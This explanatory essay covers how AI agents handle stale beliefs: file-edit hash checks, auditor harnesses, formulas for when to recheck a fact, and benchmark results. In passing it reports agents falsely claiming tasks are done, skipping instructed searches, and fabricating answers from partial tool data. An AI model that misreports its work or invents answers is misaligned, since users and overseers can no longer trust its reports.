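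Checking seems particularly useful when an agent says it has finished. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed solid objects with computer-aided design software. Agents given a single attempt declared 153 of 156 jobs done, but only 64.1% of those claims were correct. In 22 cases, the agent had produced a valid shape that didn't meet the specification, an error that is easy to miss. The paper concludes that checking when the agent claims to be done helps more than letting it keep revising, and partly retracts a more optimistic reading of its pilot study.

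### Refusing to edit a file that has changed

Suppose an agent reads a settings file and works on something else for twenty minutes while a colleague edits the file. If the agent then changes one line in its old copy and saves it over the current file, it erases the colleague's edits.

Some coding tools prevent this automatically. One such tool, whose source code is published on docs.rs, a site for software written in Rust, uses a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The tool compares the file's current hash with the one the agent expects, but only if the edit request includes the expected hash. If the two differ, the tool leaves the file unchanged and returns the message "File has been modified since last read", with an instruction to read the file again and retry.

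This kind of check blocks an action based on a stale belief even if the agent doesn't know the belief is stale. The agent also learns from the refusal that the file has changed.

Claude Code's *Tools reference*, the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, describes a rule that used to be stricter. Before version 2.1.208, the software refused any edit to a file that the agent hadn't read in the current conversation or that had changed since the agent read it. The agent can now edit a changed file if the exact text it wants to replace is still there and appears only once, or if it asks to replace every copy. The software then tells the agent that the file contains other changes.

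The newer rule checks only the text being replaced. The agent doesn't have to reread a file because someone fixed a spelling mistake elsewhere in it, but the check can miss a change that matters. Suppose the colleague switches the program from seconds to milliseconds, and the agent, still assuming seconds, then changes "timeout = 30" to "timeout = 60". The old text still matches, so the edit goes through, and the agent learns of the other changes only afterwards.

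Overwriting a whole file has less protection, because there is no old text to match. Since version 2.1.228, newer models can overwrite an existing file they have never read, if they could have read it without asking permission.

### LongHorizon-Harness: a separate auditor

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, make auditing part of every round of work. Their system divides a long task among three roles, which the same model usually plays:

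1. The *manager* keeps a written record of the task's requirements, the files produced so far and any facts that later steps will need. It can't see or touch the computer. It chooses one subtask and writes down what would count as completing it.
2. The *executor* carries out the subtask without seeing the log of earlier rounds, and then reports what it did.
3. The *auditor* inspects the resulting files, programs or screen. It may look but not change anything, and if it does change something relevant, its report can't be used to mark work as complete.
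4. The manager updates the record from the audit and chooses the next subtask. The loop can run for up to 25 rounds.

The executor's report never changes the record by itself. If the executor claimed to have locked a shed, the manager would leave the job pending until the auditor confirmed it. This is meant to keep a false claim from becoming an accepted fact, as the note about the locked shed did after a few summaries.

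The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the plain agent and by the same model with the harness.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain agent | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix desktop and command-line work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7 | 77.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 long desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 8.3 |
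| OSWorld 2.0, 34 of the tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6 | 35.3 |

The WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench results are the most convincing, because the harness used the same coding agent as the baseline. On OSWorld, the plain agent could only use the screen, while the harness could also type commands, which may explain part of the gain. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 completed eight OSWorld tasks that it had failed without it, but failed three that it had previously completed, scoring zero on two of those.

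These comparisons don't isolate the value of the auditor, because the harness also gives the agent a written record, a fresh context for each subtask and more chances to try again. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the agent had to change the heading styles in a document using the word processor's own controls. Without the harness, the agent edited the underlying code instead, saw that the headings looked right, and scored zero. With the harness, the executor used the required controls and the score rose to 0.89. The auditor only confirmed that all 15 headings had the right style, so the audit didn't cause the improvement.

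Auditing used 19% to 38% of the harness's tokens. In total, the harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the plain agent on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, it roughly tripled Qwen's token use but cut that of Claude Opus 4.7 by a third, possibly because stronger models need fewer repairs.

The harness helped most where an auditor could inspect the result directly. On Terminal-Bench's system administration tasks, such as installing programs and setting up services, the success rate rose from 59.3% to 88.9%. On data science tasks it fell from 79.2% to 66.7%, a difference of only three runs in 24. Ma and colleagues explain that some tasks depend on hidden thresholds that the auditor can't check, so the system may produce a "confidently verified wrong answer". The auditor can also confirm an outdated state if new information from the user doesn't replace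 older evidence. Luo and colleagues say the method is less suitable when progress consists of uncertain inferences, as in a diagnosis, because there may be nothing to inspect until the end.

### When to look again

An agent that rechecked everything before every action would make little progress on its task. A check is more worthwhile when the belief is more likely to be out of date and when a mistake would do more harm.

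Suppose a fact has a probability h of changing at each step and never changes back. The chance that it still holds after k steps is

(1 − h)ᵏ

Let c be the cost of a perfect check and L the loss from acting on a false belief, and assume that a change costs nothing to handle once the agent knows about it. An agent that is about to act on the belief should check first when

[1 − (1 − h)ᵏ] × L > c

The results below are for a fact that has a 2% chance of changing at each step, with a penalty of 50 for a mistake and 5 for a check.

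| Steps since the agent last looked | Chance that the fact has changed | Expected loss without a check | Check first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.9 | No |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.8 | No |
| 6 | 11.4% | 5.7 | Yes |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.1 | Yes |
| 20 | 33.2% | 16.6 | Yes |

The agent should start checking the belief at the sixth step, but it has no reason to check if it isn't going to act on the belief.

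*Irreversible actions* increase the loss from a mistake. If a mistake carries a penalty of 500, for example because the agent would send a payment to the wrong person, the agent should check from the first step. If the action is easy to undo and a mistake carries a penalty of only 4, it should never check, because the penalty for checking is larger. The right policy therefore depends on the action as well as on the memory. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can make either of two shipments to an address it remembers, with the same evidence for the address in both cases. For one shipment, rechecking would do more harm than being wrong, so the agent should go ahead. For the other, it should confirm the address first and decline to ship if it can't.

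*Noisy checks* are worth less. If the check misses one change in five, the agent should wait until the seventh step to check. If the check also raises a false alarm one time in ten, and each false alarm carries a penalty of 20 because the agent abandons a good plan, the agent should wait until the tenth. A noisy check may still be worth repeating if its errors are independent, as with the two readings of the door sensor.

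*Unknown rates of change* can make much more difference. If the true chance of change were 0.2% per step instead of 2%, the first worthwhile check would come at step 53. An agent rarely knows this rate, and it can't assume one rate fits everything, because a price may change daily while a street address stays the same for years.

*ERRAND* tested policies of this kind with Qwen3-8B in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. The agent started with 26 correct facts and had 2,000 steps, and each recheck used up actions it could have spent on its tasks. Without rechecking, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on facts that were still true, but on only 6.3% of those that relied on outdated facts.

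With the same budget, a selective agent that chose checks by their expected value had an overall success rate of 71.9%, compared with 61.9% for an eager agent that rechecked without weighing each check's value. With no limit on checking, the eager agent spent 70.7% of its steps on rechecks and still did worse than the selective agent with a limited budget. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the selective agent's advantage was much smaller, at 2.1 points.

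Fixed schedules did well only when their assumptions about the world were right. An agent that rechecked facts according to published estimates of how long they last succeeded 68.3% of the time when the true rates of change matched those estimates, but only 46.7% when they didn't. ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across a tenfold range of rates. However, the simulated facts switched back and forth at random exactly as ERRAND's formulas assume, and real changes may be less regular.

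ERRAND also corrects a flaw in the simple rule, under which a check becomes more valuable the more doubtful a fact is. If a fact is almost certainly out of date, the agent should just stop using it. The value of a check is therefore the smaller of

q × L and (1 − q) × g

where q is the probability that the fact is out of date and g is what the agent would gain by using it if it were still true. Suppose L is 50 and g is 30. When q is 90%, the check is worth only 3, which is less than its cost of 5. Checks are most valuable when the agent is in real doubt about what to do.

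*When Nothing Announces the Change* describes an agent that has learned to complete a task using a phone number, which someone then reassigns to another contact without notice. The agent can trust its saved method, verify the number, or solve the whole task again from scratch. Checking one number usually takes less work than starting over, but starting over could be better if many parts of the method may have changed.

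### Do agents check when they should?

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether agents look for changes that nobody has mentioned. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned a trip to Normandy and included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When asked directly whether the museum would be open, the same model searched the web and found that it wouldn't be.

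The main test used real people who had recently died or left office. It paired direct questions, such as whether a certain computer scientist was alive, with matching indirect requests, such as one for veteran computer scientists to invite to write a foreword. The agent failed that request if it recommended the scientist who had died. All the events were too recent for the models to have learned about them in training, so an agent had to search to find out.

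Eight leading models from the first half of 2026 nearly always found a death or departure from office when asked about it directly, at least with high reasoning effort. With the search tools their providers supply, their accuracy on deaths was typically 27.5 points lower for indirect requests than for direct ones at high effort, and 40.5 points lower at low effort. For departures from office, the gaps were 15.0 points at high effort and 18.7 points at low effort.

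Most errors on requests about deaths happened because the agent never searched for anything that could have revealed the change. Given the same search tool as the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches for 68% of these requests at low effort and 23% at high effort, although it had instructions to search before answering questions that might depend on recent events. When it searched at least twice, it was about as accurate as the other models. More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to search. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 94.5%, but Kimi-K2.6, which already searched often, stayed at 78.5%.

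These figures show that agents often fail to check even when checking is easy. They don't estimate how often agents give outdated advice in ordinary use, because Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model had recommended the affected person in all three of its attempts without search, so a check mattered in every case.

The difference between deaths and departures from office partly fits the calculation above, since officeholders change more often. But a check also matters more when a mistake would ruin the answer, so one search is justified to avoid inviting a dead person to write a foreword. Phukan and colleagues argue that agents should weigh both how often a fact changes and how serious a mistake would be.

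Agents also misjudge how long an observation stays current. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models in conversations where time passed between messages. The models sometimes relied too much on earlier tool results and sometimes too little. Encouraging an agent to check more would therefore correct its overreliance on old results but also add to its unnecessary checks.

### Why a check can fail

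*The world can change between the check and the action.* Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it affects language-model agents. An agent might see a free hour in a calendar and book a meeting in its next step, after someone else has taken the slot. An attacker could also make such a change deliberately. A file tool can check a file and edit it in one operation, which leaves very little time for the file to change. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a web browser gives agents no way to do this, so checking the page just before a click leaves less time for it to change, but it still can.

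The gap between observing the screen and acting can be long because the model's reasoning takes time. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld. In its system, NightWatch, a small model monitors the screen continuously while a larger one does the task. The small model can interrupt the larger one's reasoning when something important changes, cancel an action whose target has moved, and signal when a page has finished loading. In a colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to decide to click a cyan square. By then the squares had moved, and the click would have hit an orange one. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent's next choice was correct.

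On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch cut the share of actions based on an outdated screen from 17.4% to 8.3% with one agent and from 17.2% to 11.8% with a smaller one. With the first agent, it also cut the share of observations made too early, such as when a page was half loaded, from 9.6% to 2.6%. But the success rate hardly changed (66.3% without NightWatch and 68.0% with it), so many of the outdated actions were probably harmless. On 49 web tasks where the screen changed faster, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the first agent, though repeated runs varied by about as much. It didn't change with the smaller agent. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can think, because every observation is out of date by the time the agent acts.

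*A check may return old or misleading information.* Claude Code keeps a copy of each web page it fetches for 15 minutes by default, so an agent that fetches a page again to see whether it has changed may read the same copy. A small model also usually extracts the answer to the agent's question from the page. If the agent asked the wrong question, the answer may leave out something the page contains.

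Partial results from a tool can be worse than none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced faults into agents' tools. Agents tended to report the failure when a tool refused a request outright, but when it returned partial data, they invented an answer in up to 38% of runs, usually because they had accepted the faulty data on first reading it.

Some facts can't be observed. An agent can confirm that it sent an email but not that the recipient understood it. Other things can't be tested without using them up, such as a password that works only once.

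*The agent may not know what to check.* In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits short notes from earlier work, each linked to its source record, and can check only a few of them. A newer record may have replaced the source, but the note and its link look the same either way, so the agent finds out only if it happens to check that note.

An agent can only check the assumptions it thinks of, and the relevant fact may not be in its notes. Phukan and colleagues imagine a user who asks where to go on safari next month. A careful agent might confirm that a reserve is open without learning that a drought has driven the animals elsewhere.

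An agent can avoid repeated checks if the environment reports changes to it. Claude Code, for example, has a tool that watches a log, a folder or a running job in the background and passes on new messages as they arrive. The agent still has to choose what to watch.

### Rereading or remembering?

Perhaps agents should remember as little as possible and read the environment whenever they need a fact. A stored fact can go out of date, and a programming agent can often read the current one with a short command. Stale records also rarely look doubtful, and Murshed found that a search may still rank them first.

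An agent can also store where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. For example, the note "Prices are in the blue folder" doesn't go out of date when a price changes, only when someone moves the folder. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* that such a pointer can make an answer easier to recover even if it contains no information about the answer.

Agents can't always rely on observation alone, because it can be slow, resource-intensive or impossible. In ERRAND, the agent that rechecked eagerly spent most of its steps rechecking. An agent that remembered nothing would have to rediscover how a large program fits together every time it fixed a bug. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* therefore recommends combining memory with observation, as Claude Code does with a file of lasting project notes and tools for searching the current code.

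Looking can have consequences of its own. In theory, an observation that takes no time or resources can't harm an agent acting alone, because the agent can ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in invented worlds where this doesn't hold. The agents can travel back in time but can't change anything they have already read in a record, so looking too soon can rule out the best plan. In everyday settings, opening an oven to check on a cake lets heat out, and asking a customer to confirm an address for the third time may drive the customer away.

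The agent also needs notes of its own actions that rereading can't reveal, such as a phone call to the supplier about the missing cola.
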